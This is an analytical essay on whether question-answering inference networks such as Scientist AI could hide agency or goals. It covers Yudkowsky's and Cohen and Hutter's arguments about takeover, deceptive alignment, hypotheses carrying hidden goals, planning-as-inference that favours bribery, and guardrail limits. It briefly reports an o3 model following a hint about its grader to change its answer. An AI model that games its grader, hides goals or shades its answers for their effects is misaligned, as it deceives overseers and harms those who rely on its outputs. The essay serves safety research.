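| | Steers towards an outcome | Doesn't steer |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches** | The Sokoban network, which extends rival routes for its boxes and keeps the strongest | A network that tries codes until one matches the printout |
| **Doesn't search** | A thermostat | A network that crosses out the outputs already used |

Demski argues that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning. He also doubts that anyone can say where search begins. He lists heuristic search, Newton's method (which homes in on a solution by repeated correction), calculus and decision trees as cases between brute-force search and a lookup table. So researchers who found no search in an inference network would still have to check whether it acts as a controller. In Leela, a preference for safe play often overrides a winning move that the network has already found, and nobody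 knows whether that preference involves any search.

Demski credits Richard Ngo with the objection that the idea of a mesa-controller covers every highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding policies that are "totally myopic". He writes that a competent question-answering system of that kind doesn't systematically steer the world, even if it is misaligned. This would seem to exempt an inference network focused only on the current question, but Demski says he isn't sure how to define total myopia. It could mean that the training signal ends with the current answer, which consequence-invariant training provides. It could also mean that the network's own computation gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards, which is the property safety depends on.

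Demski also considers a narrower criterion, whether a network represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world. He suggests that a network without such an objective is unlikely to make many mistakes that serve the same end. He is probably right about elaborate plans, but a network that habitually answered "no difference" to questions about harm would make such mistakes even without an objective.

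### The argument from choosing computations

There is an argument that a search for explanations can't be separated from steering. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, responds to people who often told him that an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, wouldn't need goals. He replied that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and find a good answer among all possible ones. He suggests that people overlook this because answering a question can seem effortless. Someone who tells a stranger the time doesn't notice wanting anything, though they had to look at a watch, which they had earlier decided to buy. He imagines that an oracle could fail by filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because these are quick to answer.

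Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, trace what they call the Attention Director Argument to Yudkowsky. They write it for a network that imitates people, but it would apply to any predictor:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
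3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. Most goals are best achieved by first gaining complete control over humanity, if possible, and then devoting all available resources to the goal.
5. The part of the system that makes the decisions will recognize this and do it.

Yudkowsky doesn't spell out the last two steps in his essay. He warns that powerful optimization has side effects that people fail to foresee, and adds that he isn't calling an oracle impossible. He also has in mind a system that gathers its own information and rewrites its own code, and an inference network trained on a fixed dataset does neither.

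Still, the second and third steps are plausible for an inference network that searches. If the network can check only ten of a million codes, some part of it, the chooser, must select which ten, and training will favor a chooser that picks promising ones. A sufficiently capable chooser might try to obtain more computing power, because that would let the network check more codes.

Cohen and Hutter first note that the fourth step is most plausible for long-term goals, while predicting the answer to one question is a short-term goal. Their main reply concerns what the chooser would have to believe. To compare its options, it needs a model of what each leads to, and it could use either of two. In Model N, a choice affects only the rest of the current computation, until the answer comes out. In Model M, a choice changes the state of a computer on Earth and, through it, possibly the world outside.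 Both models can include the detailed knowledge of the outside world that the network needs to predict it, but the chooser's options can affect that world only in Model M.

Model N explains everything the chooser has experienced. Engineers build computers to make the hardware follow the program, so no choice of what to compute has ever had a visible effect on the outside world before the computation finished. Anything that happens later can't improve the current prediction. Model M fits equally well but is more complicated, so the chooser is unlikely to give it much weight. A computation might in principle disturb the hardware in a way that affects the outside world, but the chooser has never seen this happen, and if it relies on Model N, it has no reason to try.

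Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than an accurate model of the Earth. A network that models the Earth well enough to predict people also models the computer it runs on, but this covers only the choices the computer actually makes. To choose, the network must also evaluate the options it will reject, which means changing the state of that particular computer in its model and working out what follows. The laws of physics don't specify which part of the model to change, so Model M needs an additional component that does.

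### How far does the reply go?

Cohen is also an author of the 2025 Scientist AI paper, and Cohen and Hutter's reply to the Attention Director Argument suits that proposal well. Their general case for imitation doesn't carry over, because it relies on the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and a posterior doesn't imitate a human. The reply doesn't depend on that fact.

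The Sokoban network has a habit of walking in circles, apparently to gain time for planning. It learned to act outside itself in a way that helps the computation inside it, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But the habit is also consistent with Cohen and Hutter's reply. Walking around did give the network more time in training, and the reward reflected the result, so a model restricted to the current pass wouldn't have fit its experience. An inference network would have a comparable action if it could ask for more time or call tools, but not if it answers in a single pass of fixed length.

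The reply may be weakest on how much more complicated Model M is. The Scientist AI predictor would have to answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely a bank run would be if it published a forecast of 99 percent. It would therefore already represent the published number and its effects, and the missing component would only have to connect that number to the answer the network is computing.

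Suppose this takes 30 bits, enough to single out one computer among a billion. If each bit halves a model's prior probability, Model M starts at odds of about a billion to one against. On a fixed dataset the two models fit equally well, so the odds never change. But suppose the system keeps learning after deployment and its choices have visible effects outside. If Model M predicts each effect with certainty and Model N gives it even odds, thirty effects would make the two models equally probable. So Cohen and Hutter's reply works best under the conditions that consequence-invariant training imposes. It also assumes that a neural network is biased toward short descriptions in roughly this way, which is uncertain.

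Cohen and Hutter have a separate reply to deceptive alignment, the worry that a part of the network with its own goal might cooperate during training so that it can act on that goal later. During training, such a part would only have to approve another part's predictions. They write that a rock could do that, so training should tend to replace the part with something fixed or put its parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive. It also gives little protection against the chooser, because the network needs the chooser to check the right codes. The worrying case is a chooser that improves accuracy and also happens to model effects outside the computer. The main reasons to doubt that training would produce one are the complexity of Model M and the effort wasted on modeling things that don't help with the current question.

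A search can score plans by their results in the world without causing those results. To predict what a company will do, an inference network may have to compute what would serve the company's interests. Cohen and Hutter describe a subroutine that plans how to get computers manufactured by typing emails and accessing a bank account. The subroutine only writes the plan to memory, and no computers get made unless something else sends the emails. In a predictor that returns a probability, the plan is only evidence about what the company will probably do.

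### Affordances, goals and intelligence

In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the proposal, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a combination of three things, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues expect removing any one of the three to reduce the risk substantially.

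On this account, Leela has narrow affordances, since it can only pick a legal move, but it is goal-directed within the game because it favors moves that win. It would be goal-directed even if it never searched. Bengio and colleagues describe a chess network that proposes a move instantly as doing a form of implicit planning. They also describe both planning to reach a goal and reasoning to generate an explanation as optimization problems. Searching for explanations would therefore make an inference network more intelligent, but it would make the network more goal-directed only if the search scored candidates by something other than their fit to the prior and the evidence.

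Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate how easily a preference can enter. An ordinary classifier becomes goal-directed by their definition if its designers give one class double weight. Suppose the true probability of harm is 30 percent and the loss counts cases of harm twice. The best answer for the classifier is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{2 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

Giving more weight to a whole *question* does not bias the answer, because the correct probability still minimizes the loss for that question. Scientist AI's designers can therefore focus training on questions about harm, as they intend to.

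A predictor's affordances are harder to limit than they may seem. Its only output is a single probability, but a guardrail uses that probability to decide whether an AI agent may act. If the agent submits a million actions a day, the predictor can in effect block any of them. It can't propose new actions, but a tendency to pass certain kinds and block others could have large effects. The safety of such a predictor therefore depends mostly on its lack of goals.

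Scientist AI's designers partly accept that something has to choose what to think about. In the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, a generator does this by proposing hypotheses, and an estimator gives the probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator evaluates them, much as a reliable verifier can check proofs from an unreliable prover. Yudkowsky's oracle would plan how to acquire knowledge, but if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI would average over both rather than run experiments to decide between them.

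This arrangement handles false arguments better than missing ones. In the wet-grass tree, the two explanations with rain score 4 each, and no rain scores 6. If the generator omits one of the explanations with rain and the answer depends only on the explanations it proposes, the probability of rain falls from 57 to 40 percent, even though the estimator correctly scores every explanation it receives. To detect the omission, the estimator would need its own estimate of the total score, which on hard questions may require a search inside the estimator too.

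### Would it answer differently if its answers had different effects?

The three-part account doesn't provide a way to find out whether a particular network has preferences, but a causal test comes closer. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its outputs would have changed its behavior. They point out that the result depends on whether one includes the process that created the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat passes the test only if its design process is included.

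Trained networks call for the same distinction, between adaptation through retraining and adaptation within a pass. Suppose the rules of chess change so that the player who gets checkmated wins:

| System | What changes | Without retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | The checkmated player wins | Plays as before | Plays to get checkmated, if new searches supply the targets |
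| AlphaZero with its search | The checkmated player wins | Adapts where its simulations reach the end of a game | Plays to get checkmated |
| A network that gives the exact posterior | What people do after it estimates the chance that it rained yesterday | Answers 61 percent | Answers 61 percent |

Leela's network doesn't adapt within a forward pass because the board doesn't show that the rules have changed. Retraining it on the old games wouldn't make it adapt either. The adaptation comes from the search that produces the training targets, so look-ahead alone doesn't make a network an agent by this test.

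The question given to the inference network has to be chosen carefully. If the network estimates the chance of a bank run, a change in how customers react to forecasts changes the correct answer, so an accurate network should adapt for that reason alone. Yesterday's weather, by contrast, doesn't depend on what anyone does with the answer. Consequence-invariant training in effect requires that retraining never make the network adapt to a change in how people use its answer when the correct answer stays the same. The network could still adapt within a pass, because the question itself may describe how people will use the answer.

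The late version of o3 that followed a hint about its grader, and gave an even number instead of an odd one, adapted without retraining. None of the experiments on inference networks described earlier looked for anything similar, but researchers could do so fairly easily by giving a network the same evidence about wet grass in two versions of a question. In one, the town hands out sandbags if the estimated chance of rain is above 60 percent, and in the other, if it is below 60 percent. A coin toss should decide which version applies, and the question should include this fact, because otherwise the town's plan might itself be evidence about the weather. The correct answer is 61 percent in both versions. If the network's answers consistently led to more sandbags, or to fewer, it would be choosing them partly for their effects.

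The researchers should measure how often the answer crosses the threshold as well as the average error. Answering 59 percent instead of 61 adds 0.0008 to the expected cross-entropy, but it reverses the town's decision. The test could also miss a preference about something other than sandbags, or one that affects the answers only when more is at stake.

A chooser that relies on Model N would give the same answer in both versions. But it would adapt if its choices had different effects *inside* the computation, for example if checking a certain group of codes stopped producing matches. By the causal test, it is an agent whose environment is the computation itself, much as Leela and its training search together form an agent whose environment is the chessboard.

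## What if the question is how to reach a goal?

An inference network with no goals of its own can still produce something close to a game-playing policy if a user asks it how to reach a goal. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{success}) \propto P(\text{plan})\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{plan})$$

The prior is the probability that someone would use the plan, and the likelihood is the plan's chance of success. AlphaZero's search combines much the same information. It starts from the network's move probabilities and shifts them towards moves that tend to win.

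### Three ways to get a permit

Suppose a company wants a building permit within a month. It can file an ordinary application (A), hire a well-connected consultant (B) or bribe the official (C). The prior probabilities of these plans are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their chances of success are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. If the company gets its permit, multiplying each prior by the chance of success gives 0.07, 0.087 and 0.009, and dividing these by their sum gives the probabilities in the second row below. The third row shows the probabilities if the company used the same plan for five permits and got all of them, with each success independent of the others.

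| Condition | A | B | C | Chance that a plan drawn from this row works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 17% |
| One success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Five successes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 84% |
| (Maximizer) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

After one success, bribery is still improbable because few companies try it, but after five it is the leading explanation. A maximizer would pick bribery immediately because it has the highest chance of success, 0.9. Inference gets closer to optimization as the condition gets harder, even though the network and its training objective are the same in every row.

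The prior acts as a kind of safeguard. Bribery starts at 0.01 because it is illegal and most people have scruples, neither of which is part of the condition. But the safeguard weakens quickly. Each success triples the odds of C relative to B, so C overtakes B at the fourth success. A plan with the same chance of success as C but a prior of one in a billion would overtake B at the eighteenth. If ordinary plans almost never succeed, a single success is enough. Suppose they work one time in a billion, while an extreme plan with a prior of one in a million works half the time. One success then makes the extreme plan 500 times as probable as all the ordinary ones together.

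This posterior describes what successful companies did, which may differ from what would help a company succeed. If companies that bribe also tend to have powerful owners, the owners may be the real reason for their success. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* makes a more general argument that conditional probabilities only capture associations, and that nobody can learn what causes what without causal assumptions or experiments. The 2026 version of Scientist AI builds in causal assumptions and lets users ask for $P(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{plan}))$, the chance of success if someone deliberately carried out the plan. A user could have the network estimate this for each plan and then choose the plan with the highest probability, so the network itself would do no maximizing.

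### Planning as inference

Researchers have developed the same idea into a general method for choosing actions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary observation to each time step, namely that the step was "optimal". Its probability is $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the reward for that step, shifted so that it is never positive. Conditioning on every step being optimal gives

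$$P(\tau \mid \text{all steps optimal}) \propto P(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a whole sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. To find the first action, one works backward from the end and computes, for each state, the probability that all remaining steps will be optimal. The logarithm of this probability is the same soft value function as in GFlowNets. Multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as asking for five successes instead of one.

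The method goes wrong when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a safe action always earns −1, while a risky one earns 0 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action satisfies the condition with probability 0.50 and the safe one with probability 0.37, so inference gives the risky action a probability of 58 percent, although its average reward is −5. Conditioning on optimality changes beliefs about luck as well as about the action. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics. He corrects it by holding the dynamics fixed and varying only the choice of action, which reduces the risky action's probability to 1.8 percent.

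A similar problem can affect questions that ask only which plan works. In the permit example, the 0.9 already accounts for luck, so the posterior doesn't exaggerate how often bribery works. But the question doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, and a failed bribe may end in prison while a failed application costs a fee.

Conditioning on a win also differs from looking for the best move against a strong opponent. Suppose White can set a trap that wins 60 percent of games against typical players but loses to the correct reply, or play a sound move that wins 50 percent against anyone. Conditioning on a White win against a typical player raises the probability of the trap relative to the sound move. A search like AlphaZero's would look for the correct reply and reject the trap.

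*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds another shortcoming in Levine's framing and presents a modified method, K-learning, as a more principled way to handle an agent's uncertainty when it must learn to control an unknown system.

The connection to inference also holds for a common way of training chatbots. Developers give a language model a reward $r$ for text that people prefer and subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the model that maximizes this penalized reward is a posterior, with the original model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood. Without the penalty, the model would produce only the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

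If the reward for each plan in the permit example is the logarithm of its chance of success, $\beta = 1$ gives the row for one success and $\beta = 0.2$ gives the row for five. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the evidence. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for understanding this kind of training. But the equivalence works in both directions, so calling a computation inference doesn't rule out optimization.

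### Requests for plans

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking Scientist AI for action plans could, even without a formal reward, bring back the risks of instrumental goals, such as acquiring power because it helps with almost anything. They give two reasons. Sampling high-probability plans might resemble reward maximization, and a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules might lead to plans that exploit loopholes in those rules.

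Their main remedy is the guardrail. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns this a probability of 55 percent. The guardrail then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing that number would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. A probability alone can help someone carry out a plan, because they could try many recipes and keep the one with the highest number.

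Another remedy is to refuse questions whose condition is impossible or very improbable. Bengio and colleagues propose this to prevent numerical errors and loopholes, but it also limits how strongly a question can optimize, because

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{success}) \le \frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{success})}$$

If the system refuses any condition with a probability below one in a thousand, conditioning can make a plan at most a thousand times as probable. It would refuse the earlier question about the extreme plan, because success there had a probability of about one in two million. It would still answer the question about five permits, where the condition has a probability of 0.7 percent, so the limit excludes only plans that were very improbable to begin with. The system would have to check the goal as a whole, because five milestones that each have a 1 percent probability given the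 earlier ones would each pass, but together they have a probability of one in ten billion. The rule could also exclude many of the goals people most want help with, such as curing a disease soon, because they are improbable.

The same forum post objects that a system asked how to cure cancer could answer with a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. A guardrail would have to recognize that step as dangerous, even though it might well be part of the plan most likely to work. Bengio and colleagues would block a plan if it is harmful under any sufficiently plausible interpretation of the safety rules. That should help when the rules are ambiguous, but not if the predictor underestimates what the new agent would do.

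Choosing the plan with the highest estimate also favors plans whose chances the predictor overestimates. Suppose a program uses the predictor to evaluate a million plans that each have a 30 percent chance of success, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will be around 54 percent, and the program will choose that plan although it is no better than the others. Bengio and colleagues call such mistakes "false treasures" and expect averaging over many theories to make them rarer, but averaging doesn't remove errors that come from the network's approximation. The program can therefore exploit the predictor's mistakes as an attacker would, even if nobody intends it to.

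### Answers that become actions

A user can also turn the system into an agent, deliberately or not. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the resulting observations to the next query. The program supplies the memory that the predictor lacks. Similarly, they say that if a prompt states a goal, a language model trained only to predict text continues the text as a person with that goal probably would.

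If the question in such a loop is what an agent would do, the answer also reflects whatever else such agents usually want, including to keep running. Asking which action would work leaves out those other goals, although an effective plan may still include some of the same steps.

Bengio and colleagues would avoid feeding answers back into the system when they want it to be purely non-agentic, and would have another copy of Scientist AI check proposed actions. They require the checker to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and say that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse. In the 2026 version, they put any agency the system needs into explicit program code that people can audit. Their safety bound doesn't cover agents built around the predictor, and they leave the safety case for such agents to future work. Their guardrail treats withholding an answer as the safe option,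 but a program steering a car can't safely stop acting in the middle of a turn. An agent therefore needs a cautious default action instead.

Scientific research also requires actions. The forum post argues that the best way to do science is to actively seek information, so a system that can't will fall behind. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a separate GFlowNet to suggest experiments that people could carry out. It would be more likely to suggest those that would give researchers more information about which theory is right. This component does select actions for a result, namely information. Because an experiment might tamper with the source of that information, they would exclude any that do and apply the guardrail to the rest.

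### Whose goal is it?

In all these cases the goal comes from outside the network, either from the user who writes the question or from the designers of the program that asks it. If they change the goal, the plans change too. Hidden agency would be a preference that persists when the question changes. One could test for this by asking a network how White can win a chess position and then how White can lose it. A network without a preference should be about equally good at both, after allowing for how hard each task is. If it consistently gave poor advice on losing, that would be some evidence of a preference for White.

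The test is harder to apply to real-world plans, because some steps help with nearly every goal. Suppose one plan in ten begins with raising a lot of money, and that this step increases the chance of success from 10 to 40 percent. After one success, the probability that the plan included this step is 31 percent, and after five it is 99 percent. A network that returned the exact posterior would therefore suggest raising money as a step toward many unrelated goals, even if it had no preference for money. To detect a preference, researchers would have to show that the network suggests the step more often than its usefulness justifies.

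Asking for a plan also differs from training on success. Reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters, so a tendency it instils can affect answers to later questions on other subjects, whereas a condition in a question changes only the answer to that question. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent training from instilling such tendencies. It does nothing about the effect of a condition on an answer, and an accurate answer to a hard question can still be dangerous.

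### Agents inside the hypotheses

An inference network may have to plan even when nobody asks it for a plan, because some of the things it predicts are planners. Leela, for example, learned to look ahead by predicting the results of another model's searches. An inference network trained to predict a chess engine's moves would face almost the same task.

With human players, the network would also have to infer how well they play. Suppose a player is equally likely to be a master, who would find a certain knight sacrifice 80 percent of the time, or a beginner, who would find it 5 percent of the time. The probability of the sacrifice is then 42.5 percent. If the player has already made three moves that masters each choose four times as often as beginners do, the probability rises to 79 percent. The network may need look-ahead to work out what a master would see, but it uses the result as evidence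 about the master.

Such a network might still be closer to hidden agency than one that only predicts the weather. It would already contain a planner that can plan for other people's goals, so training would only have to connect that planner to the network's own answers. By Cohen and Hutter's argument, a fixed dataset creates no incentive for that connection.

The hypotheses themselves could also cause trouble. Bengio and colleagues credit the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the concern that a posterior may include hypotheses that explain the data but also contain hidden goals. Such a hypothesis might predict well for years and then give a false answer when the answer matters. They reply in the 2025 paper that a goal takes extra bits to describe, which lowers the hypothesis's prior. Ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate goal would need many more. Planning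 would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

Averaging strengthens this reply. If the risk of harm is 30 percent under an honest theory and zero under a hypothesis with 1/1,024 of its weight, the weighted average is 29.97 percent. A hypothesis with so little weight can do little to lower the estimate of a large risk. The reply is weaker if the hypothesis isn't an honest theory with a goal added to it. Describing a clever agent that works out the science for itself might take fewer bits than describing the science, and with ten fewer bits, the agent hypothesis would have 1,024 times the weight of the honest theory. The main protection is then the amount of computation needed to run such an agent inside a network.

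In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If the evidence supported such a model, the posterior would predict the harm the agent does, and the guardrail would become more cautious. This works only if the model predicts that harm correctly. If a hypothesis with false predictions of harm dominated the posterior, the safety bound would not reveal the problem, because it measures harm by that same posterior.
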